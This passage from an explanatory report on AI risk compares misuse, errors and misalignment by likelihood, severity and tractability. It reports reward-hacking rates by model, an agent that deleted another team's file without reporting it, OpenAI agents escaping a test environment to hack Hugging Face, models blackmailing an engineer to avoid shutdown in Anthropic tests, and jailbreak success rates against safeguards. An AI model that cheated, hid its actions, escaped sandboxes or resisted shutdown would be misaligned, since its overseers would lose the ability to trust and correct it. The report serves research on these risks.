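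Sorting such cases by cause and intent takes judgement. A fake video in which Ukraine's president appeared to surrender is clearly misuse. Prisons in the United States have used AI to monitor inmates' phone calls, which some people consider harmful. The prisons intended the monitoring, and the software may have worked perfectly, so the case is neither an error nor a mistakenly chosen goal. Whether it counts as deliberate harm depends on what an analyst thinks of the policy.

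Reporting bias is a bigger problem. An incident enters a public database only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. A fake video of a president is meant for a large audience, so journalists soon hear of it. But when insulin software gives a bad dose, the doctors may blame the patient's illness, and a hospital that discovers the error may settle privately.

Suppose there are 100 AI-assisted scams and 1,000 dosing errors in one year, and half of the scams become public but only 2% of the errors do. A database of public incidents would then contain 50 scams and 20 errors. A reader would conclude that 71% of incidents were deliberate, when the true share was 9%.

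The bias can also work in the other direction. Victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to come forward, and companies may keep quiet about break-ins. A secret loyalty that works as its author intends will never appear in any record, and neither will a misaligned model that hides its behaviour from its developers. Databases are therefore least likely to contain the most worrying examples of both types.

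Changes in the number of reported incidents over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. If reports double, AI may have become more dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or more journalists may be looking for stories. To compare risks, an analyst would have to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Ten accidents in 1,000 hospitals is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 100,000 hospitals.

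A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence of safety, as the hospital in Tyler found with its Therac-25. If each AI incident independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a 25% chance of seeing none in the first 1,400 incidents (0.999¹⁴⁰⁰).

Unlike these records, MIT's AI Risk Repository counts descriptions of risks rather than events. Its researchers collected 1,725 descriptions from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into the 24 categories that the expert survey later used. An entry may describe something that happens every day or something that has never happened. If 50 frameworks mentioned extinction and ten mentioned faulty medical software, that would show what their authors thought worth including, and some of them may have borrowed from the others. The number of entries in a category therefore isn't evidence of how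 likely the risk is, but the repository is useful for checking whether a list of risks has left something out.

### How often AI agents cheat

Researchers can also test models directly instead of waiting for incident reports. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the results of 17 safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of them measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes a shortcut that appears to complete a task but defeats its purpose or breaks the rules.

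*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case close to a misspecified goal in practice. An agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent freed the space, just as the robot vacuum cleaner collects dirt, but not in a way anyone wanted.

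The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each version five times. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives this table's figures for the Anthropic and xAI models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
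| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so the likelihood of AI misbehaving depends on which models people use, and no single number can describe it. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so capable agents don't inevitably cheat often.

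The true rates could be higher than such tests suggest. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treated the results as minimum estimates, because the monitor could miss cases. A more capable model may also be better at cheating without leaving signs. But a test may also count some honest mistakes as cheating. For example, an agent that deletes another team's file may not have understood that anyone needed it.

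People disagree about what this behaviour means for larger dangers. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that the same tendency will cause worse trouble when more is at stake. Some evidence supports this view. According to InternetUA, Anthropic researchers found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A month earlier, a group of OpenAI's agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped from the test environment and hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers.

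Those cases make the connection plausible, but they don't provide a probability of catastrophe. If an agent gets one million tasks a day and cheats on 0.8% of them, it cheats 8,000 times a day. At that rate, a disaster would happen about every three and a half years if one case of cheating in 10 million led to one, or about every 3,400 years if one in 10 billion did. Gray Swan's test measures the 0.8%, but nobody knows how often cheating leads to disaster.

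A low score also doesn't rule out the kind of model that MIRI fears, which behaves well only while people are watching. Agents that cheat in half of their runs are easier to catch, and companies have a strong reason not to trust them with important work.

### What an attacker could do

Tests of hacking ability are relevant to how likely misuse is. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an experiment on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike in many such exercises, the designers planted no weakness for the attacker to find, and they reviewed the design for security, so a model had to discover its own way in.

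AISI reported that both Astra models solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network to date. But for the test, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.

The result therefore shows what the models can do for someone who has got past their safeguards, or who has stolen a copy and removed the safeguards, but not what they can do for an ordinary customer.

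An attack has to pass several stages before it becomes a catastrophe, so its overall probability is a product:

chance of catastrophe = chance that someone tries × chance that they get a model without safeguards × chance that the attack works × chance that it does catastrophic harm

Each factor assumes that the attack has passed the earlier stages. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that someone tries, a 10% chance that they obtain such a model, and a 1% chance that a successful attack does catastrophic harm. If better models raise the chance of success from 2% to 100%, the overall probability rises 50-fold but is still small, going from 0.001% to 0.05%. Someone who thinks that half of all successful attacks would be catastrophic would get 2.5% instead of 0.05%. OpenAI's five conditions have a similar limit, because they require a plausible route to severe harm but don't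 measure how probable that harm is.

Gray Swan has measured part of the second factor by testing how often people can get past a model's safeguards. Attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them against GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and a company can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. Even a successful attempt produces only an answer, which may be wrong or incomplete, and the person would still have to make the weapon.

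Success also depends heavily on who is trying. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% worked. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The likelihood of misuse therefore depends more on how many people with that kind of skill want to do serious harm than on how a model responds to a typical user, and no test of a model can measure how many such people there are.

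## How severe each type could be

The Delphi survey's top level of severity doesn't distinguish a terrible outcome from the worst possible one. Some researchers think an AI system could do something worse than cause extinction, especially if it is hostile to people rather than indifferent to them.

Let V stand for what people value, on a scale where a universe with nobody in it scores zero. A system with an unrelated goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might kill everyone to get their resources, and V would fall to about zero. A system that minimised V would push it below zero. In a hospital, an indifferent system might cut off the insulin pumps because it needed the electricity, and the patients would die. A system that minimised the patients' welfare would keep the pumps running so that the patients stayed alive to suffer.

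### Fates worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from the common belief that some fates are worse than death. They cite a study in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Those patients were judging the conditions in advance, and people can be wrong about how they would cope. But some people who are living with severe illness choose euthanasia where it is legal.

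Sotala and Gloor argue that a whole civilisation could suffer such a fate. In their simplest calculation, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never exists as 0. If 4 billion people were happy and 6 billion were miserable, the total would be −2 billion, which is worse than nobody existing.

A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond everything that has happened on Earth. The scale could be this large because vastly more minds might exist one day. One estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, more than a quadrillion for each person now alive. Estimates this high assume that the minds are digital, and philosophers disagree about whether a digital mind could suffer. If it couldn't, the largest s-risks would be far smaller.

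Few of the people who might build a hostile AI would want to minimise V. Even a doomsday cult that succeeded would leave V at about zero, as the paperclip system would. The worse cases involve cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the example of a dictator who inflicts extreme punishments on rule-breakers. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and advanced technology might let a ruler keep prisoners alive indefinitely. Yampolskiy's argument that malice can include every other fault therefore applies to the worst possible hostile system, but a typical hostile system could do less harm than an indifferent superintelligence.

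### Near misses

An AI system could also minimise V without anyone intending it. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes *near misses*, in which people almost succeed in giving an AI their values but a small mistake causes enormous suffering. He uses the term for a narrow failure to reach a good outcome, rather than for a narrowly avoided disaster as in accident reports.

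In Tomasik's SignFlip example, an AI has a perfect description of human values, V, and instructions to maximise V. A cosmic ray or a programmer's slip reverses one sign, and the AI maximises −V instead. The result is worse the more accurately its makers described human values. If they had described only paperclips, the same mistake would have produced a system that avoids making paperclips. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would guard against cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the goal and compare their versions.

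In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Nothing is reversed, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because suffering isn't the AI's aim.

Sotala and Gloor describe a similar failure in systems that learn their values from people. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthetics in childbirth objected that the drugs might cause improper dreams, and thought this mattered more than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values could accept a great deal of suffering while following its instructions faithfully.

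A small error in an email can do more harm than a large one. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious message. Charles Delavan, one of the staff, replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into the account. Delavan later said that he meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

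If this is right, alignment research could at first make near misses more likely. Without it, nobody would be aiming AI at human values, so no system could narrowly miss them. Suppose early research leads to 50% of powerful systems being aimed at human values, but 10% of those have a disastrous flaw. The chance of a near miss then rises from zero to 5%. If later research raises the share aimed at human values to 95% and cuts the share of those with a disastrous flaw to 1%, the chance falls to about 1%. Tomasik doesn't know whether more research would now raise or lower the chance.

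Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough about human values to avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip system would simulate creatures in unbearable pain if that helped it make paperclips. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of what a mind is might also create far fewer minds that can feel anything. The claim that near misses are worse is therefore convincing for SignFlip and similar cases, but much less so for small errors in general.

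### Keeping a design away from the worst outcomes

A hyperexistential risk is a risk of something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed that designers keep an AI's design far enough from any design that would produce such an outcome that no simple mistake could turn one into the other. A system that maximises V breaks this rule because flipping one sign would make it maximise −V. It is also open to extortion, since anyone who wanted to control it could threaten to bring about whatever it ranks lowest.

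Designers could try to limit the harm from a sign error by adding a decoy to the AI's goal. They give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats a slip of paper with a certain code on it as the worst possible thing. If an error reverses the sign of U, the AI covers the universe in these slips, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips. Yudkowsky rejects this version because an AI able to revise its own goals would notice that the slips are a threat only because W mentions them, and would leave W out of its successors. The designers could instead choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, and give it so little weight that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent it. Even then, the decoy works only if the error reverses the whole of U. W gives no protection if the error reverses V alone, because the AI then maximises −V + W.

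Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to build early AI systems without a complete description of human values. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. People labelling its training examples would give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". If its goal were reversed, the system might then kill people, but it wouldn't have the information needed to identify torture as worse.

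Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, so designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead from one to the other. Most simple goals would get people killed, but far fewer would lead to outcomes worse than death. Designers can hope to stay well away from those worse outcomes, though this wouldn't prevent ordinary catastrophes.

Two readers who commented on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* found problems with its proposed solution. If an AI can't tell death from a fate worse than death, it won't choose the lesser evil when those are the only options, and it won't help a severely ill person who begs to die. It is also hard to see how a system could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since to discover that people value being free of pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain.

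The second problem is serious for today's language models, which learn from human writing about cruelty as well as kindness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes *personas*, bundles of related traits that a model absorbs from this writing and that later training can bring out. The group worries about spite and sadism in particular, and would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent. The essay *Varieties of doom* recalls that Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of a spiteful AI because he thought nobody would get close enough to alignment to produce anything so human. The essay cites Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that briefly threatened users, as a counterexample. Sydney shows that a model can imitate spite in conversation, but a few threatening messages are weak evidence that a much more powerful system would pursue spite as a lasting goal.

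### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts suffering risks by how the suffering comes about, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide uses the same division. The last column of this table does not come from either source.

| Kind | How it comes about | Example | Which of the three types fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else | An AI runs simulations of minds that can suffer, to predict how people will behave | Most misspecified goals, and hostile systems whose owners want only money or power |
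| Agential | An agent causes suffering on purpose | A sadistic ruler uses AI to torture people | Systems built for cruelty, and errors that reverse an AI's goal |
| Natural | No powerful agent causes it | Wild animals starve on many planets | None |

The agent in the second row can be the AI itself. In SignFlip, no person wants anyone to suffer, but the AI seeks suffering out, so the Center on Long-Term Risk counts near misses as agential. It cites OpenAI's reversed reward signal as a low-stakes case. MisconfiguredMinds is harder to place because Tomasik calls the suffering in it incidental, while the guide lists a similar case, an AI with a flawed idea of happiness, as agential.

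Incidental suffering has the best historical precedent. Farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because this makes meat cheap, and few of them want the animals to suffer. According to the guide, the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. An indifferent AI might behave the same way. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI that built millions of worker robots might give them something like pain if that was the most efficient way to control them.

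An AI with an unrelated goal could therefore push V below zero as well. After human extinction, the universe might be empty or full of suffering workers, and the second outcome is much worse. How much worse depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

Some agential risks don't fit any of the three types. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* focuses mainly on AI systems that deliberately create suffering during a conflict with each other. One system might threaten to torture simulated people because its rival cares about them. The threat works because of the rival's values, which could be exactly the ones its makers intended.

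Baumann considers natural s-risks the least worrying. Astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere, and there is little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. If people took wild animals to other planets, their suffering would count as incidental rather than natural.

### Whether anyone would notice a reversal

A system that did the opposite of what its makers wanted would be easy to spot. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several people argue that ordinary checks would catch a reversed sign and that developers would switch the system off. One also doubts that anyone would train a single system and hand it the whole economy.

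OpenAI's developers didn't notice their reversed signal until training had finished, but that model couldn't hide the result. Others in the discussion worry about a system that learns much faster, or one that understands its situation well enough to behave normally until it is deployed. Such a system would have to become that capable before anyone checked what it was doing, so the objection is strong against a reversal early in training. It is weaker against a fault that appears after release, and it hardly applies to MisconfiguredMinds, where the early results might look like success.

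Another objection is that a system can't minimise V without an accurate description of V. If the description were poor, the system would probably use people as raw material, which is the ordinary catastrophe. One person in the discussion concludes that everything about the AI would have to be nearly perfect except for a single bit, and puts the probability of that near zero.

This argument is a reason to doubt that a system would reach the absolute minimum of V, but an outcome can be far worse than extinction without reaching it. For example, a torturer doesn't need a complete theory of human values. Sotala and Gloor add that a good life depends on many things going right, while one serious fault can ruin it. A system would therefore need much less knowledge to make people miserable than to make them flourish.

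### Very small probabilities

An unlikely outcome can dominate a calculation of expected harm if it is bad enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹⁵ lives has an expected harm of one million lives, the same as a 1% chance of losing 100 million.

Tomasik gives a more troubling case, in which the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a concern about suffering could remove that millionth at most, but a reversed sign would create all the suffering that is possible. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, the concern does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no firm conclusion from it. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, which fall on opposite sides of the one-in-a-million threshold.

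Critics compare such reasoning to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an absurdly large harm if you refuse. If you always act on the largest expected harm, the stranger can get your wallet by naming a large enough threat. The comparison is fair when the probability is a guess with no evidence behind it. A reversed sign at least has a known mechanism and has happened once on a small scale, but we can't infer much from that about how often it would get past the checks on a powerful system.

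The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, so the chance of at least one may be substantial even if each is unlikely. For example, if there were twenty independent routes, each with a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one s-risk would be about 2%. But this result depends on the 0.1% estimates, and anyone can raise it by imagining more disasters. The Center on Long-Term Risk itself says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

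Even a small probability can justify an easy precaution. Checking for a reversed sign or giving death and outcomes worse than death the same label might take very little work, and a developer could do both without ranking near misses above every other danger.

### How the weight on suffering changes the ranking

In this invented example, L is the loss from people dying and from good lives that never happen, and S is the suffering that the disaster causes. A person who gives suffering a weight of *w* calculates:

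expected harm = probability × (L + w × S)

| Disaster | Probability | L | S | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel ruler uses hostile AI | 2% | 100 | 50 | 3.0 | **7.0** | 22.0 |
| A coding error reverses an AI's values | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 | 6.0 | **24.0** |
| An AI with an unrelated goal kills everyone | 4% | 100 | 1 | **4.0** | 4.2 | 4.8 |

For the first row, a weight of 5 gives 0.02 × (100 + 5 × 50) = 7. Each type ranks first for one of the three weights, even though the facts about the disasters stay the same. Rankings based on tiny probabilities can also be fragile. In the last column, if the chance of a reversal is one in 10 million instead of one in a million, its expected harm falls from 24 to 2.4, and it moves from first place to last.

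People disagree about the weight on moral grounds, so no experiment can settle the disagreement. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, and might accept a vast amount of suffering if it came with even more happiness. Other people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them the weight is effectively infinite, so only the probability and S matter. But nearly everyone would want to avoid a future with a great deal of suffering and nothing to offset it, so people who disagree about the weight can often support the same precautions.

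### Reversibility and breadth

A disaster that people can undo is less severe than one that lasts. Sotala and Gloor distinguish between a future where miserable people outnumber happy ones at some point and one where they do so across all the generations that will ever live. In the first, later generations might recover, so someone who hopes for that could prefer a brutal dictatorship to extinction, even if life under the dictatorship were worse than no life at all.

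Coding errors are usually the easiest to reverse, because the people in charge want to correct them. A dictator with obedient AI or a misaligned superintelligence that resists correction could be much harder to remove. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide emphasizes *persistent states*, conditions that the world would leave only after a very long time, if ever.

Breadth is the share of people or other beings that a disaster affects. Sotala and Gloor classify harms by breadth and intensity, so a stolen car is personal and endurable, while extinction is global and deadly. Their worst category is global and worse than death. An insulin fault that makes 100 million patients ill for a day is very broad but causes only about 270,000 years of illness in total. A ruler who tortures one million people for 30 years causes 30 million years of suffering, which is more than 100 times as much even if a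 day of torture is counted as no worse than a day of illness.

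## How much further work on each type would achieve

Even a likely and severe danger can be a poor choice for a researcher if nobody knows how to reduce it, or if thousands of people are already working on it. Good estimates of tractability are scarce. The experts in the Delphi survey gave lower figures for a world with practical mitigations, but nobody told them how much effort the mitigations would take, so their answers don't show what a doubling of effort would achieve.

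### Finding and removing errors

Testing removes common faults first. Suppose the insulin software contains three faults. One causes a wrong dose once in 1,000 doses, another once in 10,000 and the third once in a million. If hospitals give a million doses a year, these faults would cause about 1,100 wrong doses a year without testing. Testers try doses at random and correct each fault as soon as it appears.

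| Test doses | Wrong doses expected per year | Share removed by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 459 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 218 | 53% |
| 4,000 | 86 | 60% |
| 64,000 | 1.1 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 0.9 | 20% |

For a long time, each doubling of the number of tests removes a large part of the remaining harm. After 64,000 tests, very little harm is left. Only the rarest fault is likely to remain, and another doubling removes just a fifth of the remaining harm.

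Testing that misses rare faults may be good enough for wrong doses, which hurt one patient at a time, but not for a fault that could black out a country. To be 95% confident that a fault appears less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, including its ordinary variations.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. They argue that extra nines keep their value when a failure would be permanent. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% a year, civilisation lasts about ten years on average. At 1% it lasts about 100 years, and at 0.1% about 1,000. But for someone who cares mainly about the next year, the returns diminish sharply, because the first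 improvement removes nine percentage points of risk and the second removes only 0.9.

Formal verification can catch rare faults that tests miss, because a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. A proof that the Therac-25 always checked its turntable would have had to cover all 256 values of the counter behind the Yakima accident, and it would have failed at zero. However, a proof can't supply a requirement that nobody wrote down. Proofs are also much easier for small programs than for large neural networks. Engineers can prove that a separate limiter never lets the pump exceed a certain dose, even if they can't prove anything useful about the AI that chooses the dose.

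Staged deployment mostly prevents repeated accidents. Suppose a software fault harms a patient about once in 10,000 days of use at a hospital, and engineers need 30 days after the first accident to find and correct it. If ten hospitals have the software, they will use it for another 300 hospital-days in that time, with about a 3% chance of a second accident. If 5,000 hospitals have it, they will use it for 150,000 hospital-days and should expect 15 more accidents. Staged deployment doesn't prevent the first accident in either case, so it works very well for harms that people can survive and learn from, but hardly helps with a disaster they can't recover from.

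### Making misuse harder

Developers try to prevent misuse by filtering out dangerous requests and answers, and by limiting who can use a model. The evidence on filters is mixed. 80,000 Hours cites an October 2025 study in which human testers got past the safeguards of leading models in every case, and automated attacks usually succeeded 90% of the time. Gray Swan measured a far lower rate, 2.9%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and biological weapons. Filters may have improved, but the figures aren't comparable because the attackers in the 2025 study adapted their methods to the defences, while Gray Swan's figure is an average over many attempts.

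A filter does more good when attackers can't keep trying. This table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming for simplicity that attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt works | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| 1.45% | 14% | 77% |

A filter twice as good lowers a persistent attacker's chance of success only from 95% to 77%. Closing the attacker's account after ten attempts lowers it to 25%, even with the old filter. For that to work, the company has to recognise the attempts and stop the same person from opening new accounts, and neither is easy. Better filters and account closures don't help once someone has a copy of the model to run on their own computers.

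Another approach is to control what a language model knows. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes 2026 research on a training method that puts *dual-use* knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, into separate modules that operators can switch on or off. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model with the virology module on, while the public used it with the module off. If the separation is good, a clever prompt can't extract knowledge from a module that is off. However, a thief who stole the whole model would still have the module, and someone has to decide which laboratories to trust.

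Public defences don't depend on the AI model. 80,000 Hours calls pandemic prevention "an unusually solvable problem". Its suggestions include checking waste water for genetic material that is spreading quickly, stockpiling protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air in buildings. These measures would work against a virus that someone designed with AI, one that escaped from a laboratory, or one that evolved naturally.

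The benefits of measures against an outbreak don't grow smoothly with effort. Suppose each infected person would infect six others. Protective equipment halves that to three, and cleaner air halves it again to 1.5, so the disease still spreads. If early warning then prevents another 40% of infections, the figure falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The third measure ends the outbreak only because the other two are in place, so an analyst who judged any one of them alone would think it nearly useless.

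Defences against a coup are less developed. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping a balance of power between the main countries and companies, and being open about whom the most powerful systems obey. These aims are sensible, but nothing like a waste-water test exists to measure a government's progress on them.

### Whether alignment training carries over

The value of work on misalignment is harder to judge because it depends mostly on how AI systems will behave in situations nobody has tested. Training that improves behaviour only on a known test achieves little, so the most useful experiments train a model in one kind of situation and test it in a very different one.

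*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes extra training given to older Claude models at Anthropic. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one test, it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time on average.

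The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasons, and this worked much better. Finally, they tried examples in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. Sizes in the table are in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

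| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them and explaining why | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. The model was trained to give advice in conversation, yet it behaved better when acting alone with access to tools. It needed about one twenty-eighth as much training text as the model in the row above, and it also did better on a broader assessment of alignment. Training on cases like the test raised test scores but did not improve results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such narrow training can be risky because it hides the symptom that would have alerted developers to the underlying problem.

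The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

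OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar but less successful attempt to influence a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, the kind of document the model was trained on made little difference.

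The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the companies used different models, documents and later training. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that other developers might not get the same results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given the same alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The content of the documents seems to matter a great deal, and nobody yet has a reliable method for getting it right.

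In December 2026, seven months after the *Teaching Claude Why* results, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful about the field. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The failure of the obvious remedy in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. Many methods don't carry over to new contexts, and developers often learn which ones do only by trying them.

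Lindsey also says the problem may be getting harder because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Training could therefore improve while people become less able to check its results. Lindsey's team studies the activity inside the network, partly to catch bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words.

### From test scores to tractability

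Cutting misbehaviour from 22% to 1% removes about 95% of it in those tests. How much this reduces the total risk from misalignment depends on the share of that risk that comes from the tested kind of misbehaviour. The training removes about 9.5% of the risk if that share is a tenth, and about 1% if it is a hundredth. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to know the share. They say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that they have no systematic evidence about how well the methods will work on more capable models.

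Many researchers who are fairly happy with present models still expect trouble later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. According to *Returning to ARC*, even people optimistic about monitoring and control usually expect these methods to fail eventually, when human overseers can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out.

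80,000 Hours hopes that developers can combine many small improvements. If five independent measures each stopped 20% of the disasters that would otherwise occur, together they would stop about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). *Returning to ARC* suggests that the measures are far from independent and might all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they all stopped the same disasters, the total would stay at 20%. The best new project may therefore be one that would still work when the others fail, even if it is less effective on its own.

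AI systems can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the results to improve its next attempt. The best methods greatly reduced all ten faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise them for the same tests. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help.

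This makes some work on misalignment look very tractable, but only where a test can show whether a method has worked. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research in general is enormously challenging. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks for them already existed. As agents take over the measurable problems, an additional human researcher may do the most good on problems that no test can measure, such as working out whether a model would still behave well if it had real power.

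### How many people work on each danger

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. Control here means safeguards that prevent a disaster even if an AI system is misaligned. The estimate relies on a September 2025 count of roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical researchers in AI safety as a whole. Some of those 1,100 people probably work on misuse or general rules for AI, so the number working only on misalignment may be smaller.

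| Work | Estimate |
|---|---|
| All risks from AI | Fewer than 10,000 people |
| Alignment and control | About 1,000 people, and at most about $1 billion a year |
| Stopping people from using AI to concentrate power | Tens of people |
| Preventing the worst pandemics | At most about $10 billion a year |

All of these estimates come from 80,000 Hours. They are rough, and the money figures are deliberately high. On another page, 80,000 Hours says that preventing engineered pandemics gets only $1–2 billion a year.

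Effort is uneven even within misalignment. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers are trying to work out how neural networks compute their answers. If that count is comparable with the count of all technical researchers, they make up between a sixth and a third of the total. Another person in that area would be joining many others, by the standards of this small field, while other approaches may have only a few people.

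The table has no row for coding errors, and its narrow categories leave out most of the people who protect ordinary computer systems. Cybersecurity and software testing are established professions, far larger than AI safety. When a hospital's security team stops a contractor from tampering with the insulin software, it prevents a hostile AI system, although nobody on the team would call that AI safety. The same team probably couldn't find a secret loyalty in a model the hospital had bought, so its work counts fully as work on tampering but hardly at all as work on secret loyalties.

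80,000 Hours' figures for pandemics show how much this matters. The last column below is based on the assumption that expected harm and tractability are the same in every row.

| What the analyst counts | Yearly spending | Value of an extra dollar, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| All work on disease outbreaks | $130 billion | 1 |
| Work adjusted for its relevance to the worst pandemics | $1–10 billion | 13–130 |
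| Only the measures that seem most effective | Under $100 million | More than 1,300 |

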